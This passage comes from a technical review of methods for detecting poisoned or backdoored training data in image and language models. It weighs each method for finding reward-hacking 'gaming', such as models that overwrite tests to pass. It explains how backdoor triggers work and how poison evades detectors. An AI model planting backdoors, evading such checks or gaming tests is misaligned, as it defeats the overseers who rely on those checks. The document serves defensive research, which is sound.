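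In the last row, the poisoned pictures are split into thirds, each with a different pixel, and the attacker uses all three pixels together at test time. This spreads the poison's variance over several directions. Spectral signatures failed here, though they had removed almost all the effect of 500 pictures poisoned with a single pixel.

The figures for 250 pictures conflict with those of Tran and colleagues, who mostly succeeded with that many. Weak triggers don't fully explain the difference, because Tran and colleagues left only about ten poisoned pictures when the trigger worked equally well.

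According to Hayase and colleagues, the failures occur because clean activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and the poison often lies along a direction in which they vary little. The Python and JavaScript runs posed the same problem, since the harmless difference between languages had more variance than the gaming did. A defender who knew how much the clean samples vary in each direction could whiten the data, which means dividing out that variation so that the clean samples have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the coding example, whitening would reduce the variance between languages from 3.25 to 1 and leave the variance along the gaming direction at 2.71, so the test would find the right direction again.

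But the defender has only the mixture of clean and poisoned data. The poison increases the variance along its own direction, so whitening with the mixture's variances would shrink that variance to 1 as well and remove the signal. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate of the clean data's variances, which a minority of poisoned samples cannot shift far.

The procedure first reduces the 4,096 activations to a smaller number of directions, k, because a robust estimate in all 4,096 would need many more samples than the 5,000 in a class. It then estimates the mean and covariance of the clean data and whitens all the samples. Each whitened sample $h_i$ finally receives the score

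$$\tau_i = \frac{h_i^{\top} Q\, h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\Sigma - I)}{\lVert\Sigma\rVert_2 - 1}\right),$$

where Σ is the covariance of all the whitened samples, poison included. If there were no poison, Σ would be close to the identity matrix I. The matrix Q gives more weight to directions with excess variance, and α controls how much more. At α = 0, all directions count equally and the score is just squared distance from the centre. As α grows, the score approaches the one that spectral signatures use, which depends on the top direction alone. With 250 poisoned pictures divided between two triggers, distance left 69 of them, the top direction left 97, and the compromise value α = 4 left 30.

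Robust estimation greatly improves detection. Of 125 poisoned pictures with a single-pixel trigger, SPECTRE found none without whitening, 51 with ordinary whitening, and 124 with robust whitening.

In another set of tests, the attacker altered pictures to make them hard to classify but labelled them correctly. Spectral signatures removed all 250 poisoned pictures of one type, but only 1 when there were 125. A detection threshold like the one Baik and Silverstein proved would produce this kind of abrupt drop. SPECTRE removed all 125, and all 62 in a smaller test.

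SPECTRE still needs the defender to supply the poisoned fraction, and it removes 1.5 times that amount. It identifies the class the attacker targeted by picking the one with the highest average score. This was correct in every experiment where the trigger worked more than a third of the time. Because the rule always selects a class, it cannot by itself show that a dataset is clean.

Later results for SPECTRE are mixed. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on an attack against distilled datasets, which are small synthetic sets that stand in for large ones. SPECTRE separated the poison on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but failed on CIFAR-10 and was never more than 50% accurate on a third image set, STL10. It also has not fully displaced the 2018 method it improved on, which *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) still tunes for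 models that process code.

### CUBE and text

*A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (2022) introduced CUBE, a clustering detector for text. CUBE trains a small language model on the suspect data and clusters its activations with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions without needing their number in advance. Clean data can therefore form a single cluster, whereas k-means with two centres always splits it in two. The researchers report that CUBE effectively removes poisoned samples.

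CUBE is less precise on models that write answers instead of choosing labels. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 10% of the samples in question-answering data for Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and ran CUBE on the data. On one dataset, WebQA, CUBE found all the poison from each of four attacks, but its F1 score, which combines the share of poison found with the share of flags that are right, was only 49% to 53%. Because CUBE found all the poison, these scores mean that only about a third of its flags were right and that it discarded roughly a fifth of the clean samples. The backdoors disappeared, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 0.6 to 4.9 percentage points.

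*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) reports the same problem with another model, Vicuna-7B. CUBE's silhouette scores on WebQA were negative, which means samples tended to lie closer to another cluster than to their own. Both papers propose their own detectors, which use gradients instead of activations, so neither is a neutral evaluation of CUBE, but their findings agree.

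A likely reason is that free-form question answering has no class labels. Training a classifier pulls samples with the same label together, so the detector can look for outliers within each label. Without labels, the clean samples spread out. Agent runs have no class labels either. A developer could group them by task, but most groups would contain far fewer than 5,000 runs.

### Why the suspect cluster needs a size limit

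*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, September 2026) combines the two 2018 methods and tests the result on medical images. Within each class, the detector ranks images by their spectral score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. It also splits the class into two clusters with k-means. Images in the smaller cluster get a flag of 1 if that cluster makes up at most 35% of the class. All other images get a flag of 0. The fused score is the average of the rank and the flag.

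Without the 35% limit, the detector would flag the smaller cluster of every clean class, since k-means always produces one. The limit is based on the assumption that clean classes split fairly evenly and poisoned classes split unevenly.

Tamang used PneumoniaMNIST, whose training set has 4,708 small chest X-rays, and CIFAR-10 for comparison. The trigger was a white three-by-three square. Each row below averages five training runs, and the third column is determined by the class sizes.

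| Images | Share of dataset poisoned | Share of target class poisoned | Spectral AUROC | Poison found by clustering | Fused AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| X-rays | 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| X-rays | 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

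The fused detector easily beats the spectral one on the X-rays, but much of the gain comes from making up for the spectral detector's ranking within each class. That ranking gives the clean classes top-ranked images too, and these tie with the poison. Even if the spectral score put every poisoned X-ray above every clean one in the target class, its AUROC over the whole dataset would be only about 0.99, 0.94 and 0.90 at the three rates, and the measured values are almost exactly these. Clustering alone already found nearly all the poison, and Tamang doesn't claim that the fused score improves on it.

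In the last row, detection failed completely, although the trigger worked 97.2% of the time. At this poisoning rate, the attacker adds 5,000 poisoned images to a class of 5,000, so half of the resulting class is poisoned. If the clusters separate the poisoned images from the clean ones, each holds about half of the class, and the detector flags neither because it only flags clusters below 35%. Tamang confirmed that the detector flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of the five runs, but did not examine whether the clusters had separated the poisoned images. Tamang does not explain why the spectral method failed, but the variance argument predicts it, since the outlier score is useless when half of the samples are poisoned.

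Harmless splits can also fall under the limit and be flagged. On clean CIFAR-10 data, two of the five runs flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images, and Tamang does not know why. A class has 5,000 images, so these counts would fit a single clean class splitting with 34.6% or 30.0% of its images on the smaller side, just under the limit. Chen and colleagues' two clean classes that split 70/30 would also have fallen under it.

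Changing the limit would not help much. A limit of 25% would clear those clean classes, but it would also remove the correct flags on the X-rays at 10% and on CIFAR-10 at 5%. Agent runs would be harder still because they naturally form groups of all sizes. If 20% of the runs involve databases, they could form their own cluster, and the detector would flag them all.

### Fixed quotas

Spectral signatures and SPECTRE avoid the question of cluster size by removing a number of samples set by the defender. They remove that many however well they rank the samples. If the number is 1.5 times the number of poisoned samples, a third of the samples removed from the target class are clean even when the ranking is perfect. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, the spectral test mostly found no poison, although its quota was 135 images in a class that contained 100 poisoned ones.

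A quota that is too small misses poisoned images. Tamang also tried a stricter rule, which flags an image only if clustering flags it and its spectral score is in the top tenth of its class. In one run on the X-rays, the target class held 1,449 images, 235 of them poisoned. The rule flagged all 145 images in the top tenth, and all were poisoned. It could not flag the other 90 poisoned images, however high their scores, because the quota was full.

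A defender might guess a sensible upper bound on the amount of poison from what an attacker could plausibly insert, but can't do this for gaming because gaming rates differ so much between models.

In *From Theory to Practice*, Jhuma and Faisal (2025) tested a spectral method on posts about a respiratory virus. A language model was to classify the posts as positive, negative or neutral after seeing a few labelled examples in its prompt. Jhuma and Faisal poisoned the examples by swapping in synonyms or inserting "not", turned each one into a list of numbers with a separate sentence-encoding model, and flagged the top 2% by spectral score. This flagged 873 of 50,285 examples, or 1.74%, and they concluded that it had isolated "a small but meaningful fraction of poisoned support examples". But the 2% cutoff largely determined how many examples were flagged, so the count isn't evidence that those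 examples were poisoned.

A rule that flags the top 2% of examples will flag about 2% of any dataset, however much of it is poisoned. Jhuma and Faisal varied the poisoned share from 25% to 100%, and their procedure flagged 874 examples each time. At 100%, it passed the other 49,411 poisoned examples as clean.

Their detection rates have the same flaw. For the 25% case, they report that the defence detected 6.95% of the poison, which is the 874 flagged examples divided by the 12,571 poisoned ones. This counts every flag as correct. If the procedure had flagged examples at random, only about 219 of the 874 would have been poisoned, a detection rate of 1.7%, but the reported figure would still have been 6.95%. There was also little reason to expect the scores to single out the poison, because the encoder had never trained on it and so had not learned to amplify it.

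## Planted poison: loss, gradients and influence functions

Activations show how a trained network represents a sample. The loss shows how quickly the network learned the sample, and the gradient shows how the network would have to change to learn it better. Detectors that use the loss or gradients can look for poison during training or even before it starts. They also need assumptions, and detecting one kind of poison can require the opposite of the assumption that works for another.

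### Poison that the network learns quickly

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10's training pictures with each of nine backdoor attacks and tracked the average loss on poisoned and clean pictures separately. In all nine cases, the loss fell much faster on the poisoned pictures than on the clean ones during the first few epochs (passes through the training data). In six, the loss on the poisoned pictures was close to zero after two epochs.

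Their explanation is that a trigger is a much easier clue to the label than the features that distinguish a cat from a dog. An attacker can't easily avoid this, because a trigger that is hard to learn either fails or needs more poison. In their experiments, the loss on the poisoned examples fell faster when the attack was stronger and when more of the data was poisoned.

Flagging the samples with the lowest loss after a few epochs works badly as a detector. Some poisoned pictures keep a high loss even while the average falls, and by epoch 20 many clean pictures also have a low loss. When the trigger was a small grid pattern, only 26% of the lowest-loss pictures on CIFAR-10 were poisoned.

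Li, Koren and colleagues therefore change the training itself for the first 20 epochs. If ℓ is a sample's ordinary loss, the network minimises

$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell, \qquad \gamma = 0.5.$$

While ℓ is above 0.5, the sign is positive and training lowers the loss. Once ℓ drops below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. A loss of 0.5 means the network gives the labelled answer a probability of about 61%, so this rule stops it from becoming confident about clean pictures. The loss on poisoned pictures falls so fast that it ends up below 0.5 anyway. After 20 epochs, the method isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. With this rule, every isolated picture was poisoned, on CIFAR-10 and on two other image sets.

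That 1% amounts to 500 pictures, while the attacker had poisoned 5,000. When a network was retrained from scratch without the 500, the trigger still worked 100% of the time. Anti-Backdoor Learning instead uses them to unlearn the backdoor. Near the end of training, it raises the loss on the isolated pictures while lowering it on all the others, which breaks the link between the trigger and its label. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average success rate fell from 97.7% to 7.7%, and accuracy on clean pictures did not fall. Isolating the pictures took about four minutes, less than a tenth of the training time.

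| Trigger | No defence | Defended, 10% poison | Defended, 50% poison | Defended, 70% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid pattern (BadNets) | 100% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Watermark (Trojan) | 100% | 3.8% | 16.1% | 29.3% |
| Pattern blended into the whole picture (Blend) | 100% | 16.2% | 27.3% | 62.3% |
| Different for each picture (Dynamic) | 100% | 18.5% | 25.7% | 69.4% |

The figures are the share of triggered pictures on which the attack works. The first row contrasts with the outlier tests, which work only when the bad samples are a minority. Anti-Backdoor Learning only needs the bad samples to be easier to learn than the clean ones, and a larger share of poison makes them easier still. This assumption is more promising for gaming, which is often common.

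The defence worked less well against blended triggers. Li, Koren and colleagues suspect this is because these triggers resemble patterns that occur naturally in clean pictures. This can't be the whole explanation, because another attack that spreads its trigger over the whole picture fell to 0.1%. The attack that survived best, at 29.8%, builds its trigger by combining ordinary features of clean pictures. Loopholes are also ordinary features of a task, so gaming may be closer to this attack than to the grid pattern.

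The 1% quota, like the spectral methods' quotas, applies even when nothing is poisoned, but on clean CIFAR-10 data it lowered accuracy only slightly, from 89.1% to 88.4%.

### When a high loss is the warning sign

Suppose an annotator has labelled a picture of a frog as "ship". Nothing in the picture predicts that label, and thousands of other frog pictures train the network to predict "frog". The network can fit the mislabelled picture only by memorising it, which takes longer, so the picture's loss stays high after the loss on most others has fallen. To find random labelling errors, one can therefore look at the samples with the highest loss.

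A defender who applies that rule to a backdoored dataset removes difficult clean pictures and keeps the poison. If the dataset has labelling errors instead, removing low-loss examples discards the easiest clean pictures and keeps the errors. The defender can't tell from the loss alone whether a dataset has a backdoor or labelling errors.

The evidence conflicts even for backdoors. In 2019 Shen and Sanghavi reported that early in training, networks are more accurate on clean samples than on poisoned ones, and proposed training on the samples with the lowest loss. Li, Koren and colleagues reply that the earlier work tested only simple backdoors. But simple triggers were among the fastest to learn in Li, Koren and colleagues' own experiments, so the simplicity of the backdoors doesn't explain the disagreement.

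Some poisoned samples have neither unusually high nor unusually low loss. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) studies attacks that leave every label correct and use no trigger. To make the network misclassify one particular picture, the attacker changes some training pictures too slightly for a person to notice. Removing the samples with the highest loss, or those about which the network was least confident, mostly removed clean pictures.

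Gamed solutions in a set of training examples would probably have a low loss. Khalifa and colleagues' models could cheat on any puzzle by overwriting the test in the same way, while an honest solution has to fit the numbers in each puzzle. In reinforcement learning, however, the losses of gamed and honest attempts may hardly differ, because the model writes the samples itself, so both kinds are already likely under it.

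### Gradients that resemble no others

A per-sample gradient contains far more information than the loss, because it has one number for each parameter. In the attacks that Yang and colleagues studied, the attacker manipulates these gradients. Say the attacker wants the network to call one particular bird a dog. The most direct way would be to add the picture of the bird to the training data with the label "dog", but anyone who checked the data could spot it. The attacker instead alters many pictures of dogs so that their average gradient is close to the one the mislabelled bird would have produced:

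$$\nabla \mathcal{L}(\text{bird}, \text{“dog”}) \approx \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} \nabla \mathcal{L}(\text{dog}_i + \delta_i, \text{“dog”}),$$

where P is the set of altered pictures and δ is the small change to each. Training on correctly labelled dogs then moves the network as if it had trained on the bird.

Yang and colleagues found that, for a network trained from scratch, the attack needed only 8% of the poisoned pictures to succeed. The other 92% did not contribute because the limit on visible changes kept their gradients too far from the desired one. The effective ones were made from different pictures of dogs, and their gradients move towards the bird's gradient by different routes. During training, these gradients therefore stop resembling those of other dogs and also differ from one another.

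Yang and colleagues' defence, EPIC, removes samples that are isolated in this way. After 10 to 30 epochs of ordinary training, it chooses representative samples (medoids) in each class, totalling 10% to 30% of the data, so that every sample has a representative with a similar gradient. It then assigns each sample to its nearest representative and drops any representative that has no other sample assigned to it. It repeats this every few epochs as the gradients change. To save time, it uses only the gradient with respect to the last layer's input.

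The test of EPIC used 100 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, each with 500 altered pictures and one target. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 45% of them. EPIC lowered this to 1%, but also lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 90.3%. With a smaller set of representatives, the attack succeeded 2.3% of the time and accuracy was 92.5%. Spectral signatures kept accuracy slightly higher, at 93.0%, but the attack succeeded in 10% of cases.

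The loss of accuracy suggests that EPIC also discards useful clean pictures. A photo of a rare dog breed from an odd angle, for example, may well have an isolated gradient too. Accuracy did not fall when the network had already learned its features from clean data and only the last layer was trained on the poisoned data. In that setting, EPIC cut the success rate of another attack of this kind from 86% to 1%.

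The spectral signatures test assumes that bad samples shift the data in a common direction, while EPIC assumes that each bad sample is unlike anything else. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could evade EPIC with poison whose gradients form clusters, but expect such poison to be hard to make. A rarely used method of gaming might produce an isolated gradient, but one that a model repeats in hundreds of runs would more likely produce a cluster, and EPIC would keep those samples.

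### Gradients that cluster together

Language models that write free text gave CUBE trouble because their clean activations don't form compact groups. GraCeFul, the detector proposed in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, clusters gradients instead. It is meant for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, and it runs before the fine-tuning starts:

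1. Take one sample at a time and compute the gradient for the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each word or word fragment (token) in its vocabulary. This gradient is a very large table of numbers.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the table as a sum of waves, as image compression does with a photograph.
3. Keep the slowest waves, 1/64 of the total, and reduce them to 32 numbers.
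4. Divide all the samples into two clusters according to the angles between these lists of numbers.
5. Discard the smaller cluster.

The idea for the transform came from earlier findings that networks learn the low-frequency part of a backdoor first. The meaning of "low frequency" is not obvious here, though, because the units of a hidden layer have no natural order. Neighbouring units may have nothing in common, unlike neighbouring pixels in a photograph, which usually have similar colours.

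The gradients cluster because every poisoned answer in the experiments ends with the same invitation to click on a malicious link. Each poisoned sample pushes the model towards the same words, while clean samples push it towards different answers. On poisoned trivia questions, the gradients formed tight, clearly separate groups.

Zhao and colleagues tested GraCeFul and their own GradSentry in the same Llama-2-7B experiments as CUBE. They used four question-answering datasets, each poisoned with four attacks. The attacks used rare words, a fixed sentence, words in two separate parts of the prompt, or the whole prompt rewritten in the style of the Bible. They then ran all three detectors on data with no poison.

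| Dataset | Poison found by GraCeFul | Poison found by GradSentry | Unpoisoned data discarded by CUBE | By GraCeFul | By GradSentry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 89–90% | 100% | 20.6% | 47.5% | 10.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 100% | 33.8% | 4.3% | 0.06% |
| CoQA | 99–100% | 100% | 43.2% | 22.4% | 0.06% |
| NQ | 98–100% | 100% | 8.8% | 8.3% | 0.6% |

When the data was poisoned, almost everything GraCeFul flagged in these tests was poison. It missed a tenth of the poison on WebQA, but that was too little to keep the backdoor working. When WebQA contained no poison, GraCeFul still discarded nearly half of it, because, like k-means, it makes two clusters even when there is no poison to separate.

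### Scoring each gradient by itself

GradSentry scores each sample using only that sample's gradient, without clustering. It takes the same output-layer gradient as GraCeFul, keeps the first eighth of its rows and columns, and measures how many directions the gradient is spread over.

Any table of numbers can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. GradSentry computes the 16 largest, σ₁ to σ₁₆, turns them into shares that add up to 1, and calculates the entropy of the shares:

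$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_{l=1}^{16}\sigma_l}, \qquad \bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j.$$

The score is 0 if one pattern accounts for the whole gradient, 0.5 if four equally strong patterns share it, 0.75 if eight do, and 1 if sixteen do. A high score marks a sample as suspect.

GradSentry draws a smooth curve through the distribution of scores, looks for one hump of low scores and one of high scores, and places the threshold in the valley between them. If it can't find two humps, it uses 0.7. Because the threshold is based on the scores, GradSentry does comparatively little damage to clean data.

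GradSentry doesn't compare samples with one another, so it also works when most of them are poisoned. It found all the poison at every poisoning rate from 1% to 90%. At rates above 50%, its average F1 score was 98.8%, while CUBE and GraCeFul fell to 50% or less. It was also the fastest of the three, at 20 to 50 milliseconds per sample, or about 6 to 14 hours for a million samples.

The method did worst on WebQA. With 10% poison, it found all the poisoned samples, but only a little more than half of the samples it flagged were poisoned, so its F1 scores were 70% to 73% and it discarded roughly 8% to 10% of the clean samples.

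Zhao and colleagues argue that a poisoned sample has a high score because it has two jobs. It must preserve normal answers and also teach the model to connect the trigger with the malicious output, which spreads its gradient over more directions. But their formula for the gradient suggests a more mundane possibility:

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - e_{y_t})\, h_t^{\top}.$$

Here T is the number of tokens in the text the model trains on, $h_t$ is the model's internal state at token t, and $p_t - e_{y_t}$ is the gap between its prediction and the correct token. Each token adds a rank-one matrix, so a gradient from T tokens has at most T singular values above zero. If the loss covers only the answer, as is common in fine-tuning, an answer of eight tokens or fewer cannot score above 0.75. The best thresholds on three of the four datasets were almost exactly 0.75.

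Clean answers to trivia questions are often just a name or a date. Every poisoned answer has the malicious sentence added to it, which makes it perhaps a dozen tokens longer. GradSentry might therefore be detecting long answers. The experiments can't rule this out, because all the attacks add the same sentence. GradSentry still found all the poisoned examples from an attack that Zhao and colleagues designed to evade it, but that attack added the sentence too. Repeating the experiments with clean answers as long as the poisoned ones, or with a backdoor that changes an answer without lengthening it, would test whether GradSentry is detecting length.

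If length does explain the scores, they would be little use for agent runs, which can have thousands of tokens whether or not the agent is gaming. A related doubt applies to GraCeFul, because both detectors examine a model that has not yet trained on the poison. That model has no backdoor, so they can only pick up what is unusual about the sample itself. A malicious link at the end of a trivia answer is very unusual, but a line of code that changes a test may look much like thousands of legitimate edits.

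### Influence: from a bad output back to its source

An influence function estimates how much each training sample contributed to a particular output. Suppose a model produces a malicious link and its developer wants to know which training samples caused it. The developer could find out exactly by removing each sample in turn, retraining the model, and checking whether the link becomes less likely, but a dataset of 10,000 samples would require 10,000 training runs. Influence functions approximate the results of those runs without retraining.

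Koh and Liang brought the technique from statistics to deep learning in 2017. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, write the influence of training sample $z_k$ on an output as

$$I(z_{\text{out}}, z_k) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{out}})^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_k).$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- ∇L(z_k) is the gradient of the training sample's loss. Giving the sample more weight in training pushes the parameters in the opposite direction.
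- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse turns the push into an actual movement. In a sharply curved direction, the other samples hold the parameters in place and the push moves them very little. In a flat direction, the same push moves them a long way.
- ∇L(z_out) is the gradient of the loss on the output in question, and it shows how much that movement changes the output.

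The loss on an output is low when the model assigns it a high probability. A negative influence therefore means that extra weight on the training sample makes the output more likely. If the output is bad, the developer should first inspect the samples with the most negative influence.

Take a model with two parameters. The training loss has a curvature of 4 along the first, which most samples use, and 0.25 along the second, which hardly any do. The inverse Hessian then multiplies the first component by 0.25 and the second by 4. Let the gradient for the bad output be (1, 1), and compare three training samples:

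| Sample | Gradient | Product with (1, 1) | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | −0.5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | −4 |
| C | (1, −0.5) | 0.5 | +1.75 |

With the Hessian included, B has eight times as much influence as A, although A seems to be the main cause of the bad output without it. This is because many other samples constrain the parameter that A affects, while the one B affects is nearly free to move. The Hessian also changes the sign of C's influence. Extra weight on C would make the bad output less likely, although C's gradient alone appears to show the opposite.

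We can use these numbers to predict the effect of removing a sample. With 1,000 training samples, removing one is the same as changing its weight by −1/1,000, so removing B would raise the loss on the bad output by about 0.004. The estimate is good for small changes in weight but becomes less reliable as they grow.

### Why the Hessian causes trouble

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Neither is usually true of a neural network. The loss is completely flat in some directions, and the formula can't divide by a curvature of zero. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian would also have about 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

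The usual remedy for flat directions is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. In the example, λ = 1 changes the influences of A and B to −0.4 and −0.8, so B's influence is twice A's instead of eight times. When λ is above 3.5, A's influence is larger in magnitude than B's.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, argue that a stealthy backdoor must lie mostly in flat directions, because a change in a sharply curved direction would harm the model's ordinary answers and reveal the backdoor. If they are right, damping weakens the signal in the directions where a backdoor mostly lies.

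A newer variant avoids the inverse by making many small random changes to the trained parameters and measuring whether the losses on two samples rise and fall together. They tend to do so if both losses depend on the same parameters in the same way. Keenan and colleagues apply this method while a model is in use, to compare its outputs with a trusted set.

### Adding up the steps of training

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, leaves out the Hessian and follows the training instead. If the model takes a training step on sample z with step size η, its parameters move by −η∇L(z). The loss on another sample z′ then falls by about η∇L(z′)·∇L(z). TracIn adds up these amounts over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

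$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{t} \eta_t\, \nabla L(z'; \theta_t)\cdot \nabla L(z; \theta_t).$$

A large positive value means that training on z made z′ more likely, so the sign is the reverse of the one in Koh and Liang's formula.

Early checkpoints are important for finding backdoors because the loss and its gradient both approach zero as the model becomes certain of an answer. Suppose the product of the gradients for a poisoned sample and a triggered output is 1 at the first checkpoint. If both gradients shrink to a hundredth of their size by the last checkpoint, the product there is 0.0001, and nearly all of the evidence comes from the first. In Anti-Backdoor Learning, the loss on most kinds of poison was nearly zero after two epochs, so a developer who had saved only the finished model would have very little evidence.

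### Searching without a bad output

Both formulas start from a known output and trace it back to the training data behind it. This is useful after an incident but doesn't reveal a backdoor whose trigger nobody has found. The same limit applies to gaming. A developer who caught one of Khalifa and colleagues' models overwriting a test could start from that run and look for the training solutions that taught the model to do so, but couldn't count on the search to return solutions that taught other ways of cheating.

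A developer who has seen no bad output can still look for poison by computing each training sample's influence on itself. This self-influence is large when the model could hardly have learned the sample from the rest of the data. In the example, its absolute value is 1 for A, 4 for B and 1.25 for C, so B stands out.

B stands out because few other samples use the second parameter. If the attacker plants ten times as many samples like B, the curvature along that parameter grows roughly tenfold, to 2.5, and B's self-influence drops to 0.4, below A's. The model can now easily learn each poisoned sample from the others. Khaddaj and colleagues' strength measure failed for the same reason when 5% of the data was poisoned. Self-influence is therefore better suited to finding labelling errors and other one-off oddities than to finding a repeated trigger or widespread gaming.

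In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022), Hammoudeh and Lowd proposed a different approach. They observed that ordinary influence estimates give too much weight to samples and training steps with large losses. Their renormalised version scales every gradient to the same length, so only its direction counts. This helps detect poison that the model learned early and whose gradients have become small.

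They then look at the inputs on which the model makes predictions. An ordinary prediction depends moderately on many training samples, whereas the prediction on an attacked input depends unusually strongly on a small group. An input with that pattern is suspect, and the small group is probably the poison. The developer doesn't need to know that the prediction is wrong, but does need to examine the attacked input. Gaming that a model learned from thousands of samples would not depend on a small group.

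### The dispute over language models

For several years, the Hessian took so much computation that nobody had applied influence functions to models with more than 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) describes an approximation that works for language models with up to 52 billion parameters, and its estimates were competitive with those of methods that need much more computation. Keenan and colleagues cite this work as evidence that influence captures more than surface similarity, because in logic problems it connected samples that relied on the same kind of step-by-step reasoning.

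However, an accurate approximation of the formula may not detect bad data well. Li, Zhao and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned the models on mixtures of data, training only a small set of added parameters to keep the Hessian manageable. They then checked whether the highest-ranked training sample for an output from the fine-tuned model belonged to the category that should have caused that output. In one test, the output was a harmful answer, and the right category was the 20 harmful samples mixed in among harmless ones.

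They compared three influence methods with a much simpler one called RepSim, which ranks training samples by how similar their activations are to those for the output. The results for Llama-2 were:

| Task | Three influence methods | RepSim |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful samples, 50% of the data | 93–95% | 98% |
| Harmful samples, 25% | 29–53% | 98% |
| Harmful samples, 8% | 0.1–7% | 98% |
| Backdoor samples, one trigger | 72–73% | 100% |
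| Backdoor samples, five triggers | 26–43% | 100% |
| Same type of arithmetic problem | 98–99% | 100% |
| Same emotion in a sentence | 27–33% | 89% |

In the third row, a random choice would be right 8% of the time, so the influence methods did worse than chance. Something other than harmfulness must have pushed harmless samples to the top. Large gradients are one possible cause, given what Hammoudeh and Lowd observed, but the results don't establish this. On Mistral, the influence methods did somewhat better in this test, at 10% to 21%.

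Li, Zhao and colleagues give three reasons for the failures. Hessian approximations introduce errors, and fine-tuning often stops before it reaches a minimum. The third reason, which would remain even with a perfect Hessian, is that a change in parameters need not produce a corresponding change in behaviour.

RepSim missed more harmful samples than the table suggests. In the 8% test, its top-ranked sample was nearly always harmful, but its top 20 contained only about half of the 20 harmful samples on Llama-2 and about 16% on Mistral. It did much better with backdoors, finding at least 89% of the samples with the right trigger.

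The tests also favour RepSim in one respect, because Li, Zhao and colleagues count a sample as influential if it belongs to the right category, and samples in a category tend to look alike. Harmful requests have similar subjects, and backdoored prompts contain the same trigger. Similarity might be less useful for finding gaming, because the training sample that most resembles a gamed solution could be an honest solution to the same puzzle, identical except for the cheat.

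Changing the training data and seeing what happens to the model is more informative. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on many sets of poisoned samples and found that influence scores for individual samples poorly predicted the samples' combined effect. A developer who deletes the highest-scoring samples may therefore leave behind a group that together can still install the backdoor, and would have to retrain the model to find out.

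## Poison of kinds the detectors were not designed for

Most of the poison in the earlier detection experiments had a fixed trigger or a fixed malicious sentence, and it usually made up at least 1% of the data. Gaming doesn't necessarily have a fixed trigger or sentence, so results on poison without one are better evidence of whether the detectors can find gaming. The detectors mostly do badly on this kind of poison, although the experiments don't always show why.

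### Insecure code without a trigger

Suppose a company trains a model to write programs from short descriptions. An attacker leaves a description unchanged but replaces its secure program with one that does the same job and has a security hole. The description contains no odd words, and the program works. Such a sample resembles a gamed solution more than a picture of a stop sign with a yellow square does.

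In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) planted programs of this kind in a set of 1,200 Python samples and fine-tuned three small models on it: CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5. The detectors were spectral signatures, activation clustering and Semgrep, a tool that searches source code for known insecure patterns. Semgrep needs no labelled poison or trained model, but security experts had to write its rules. The table gives F1 scores for spectral signatures on each model and for Semgrep.

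| Share poisoned | Spectral, CodeBERT | Spectral, AST-T5 | Spectral, CodeT5+ | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| 15% | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.70 |

Activation clustering's best result was 0.40, on AST-T5 with 20% poison. When the data contained no poison, one variant flagged 61% of the samples on CodeT5+ and another flagged 1%.

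The spectral test scored low partly because of a quota on how many samples it flagged. The reported rates imply that it flagged about 120 samples, a tenth of the data, in nearly every run. Since 240 samples were poisoned, even a perfect ranking would have found only half of them, for an F1 score of 0.67. The ranking was also poor. Picking 120 samples at random would have caught about 24 poisoned ones, while the test caught about 60 on CodeT5+, 29 on AST-T5 and 5 on CodeBERT.

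The ranking may be poor because Improta took the activations from the encoder, which in models of this type normally receives only the description. A secure sample and its poisoned version have the same description, so the encoder would produce the same activations for both. The test could then do better than chance only if the attacker had poisoned particular kinds of task.

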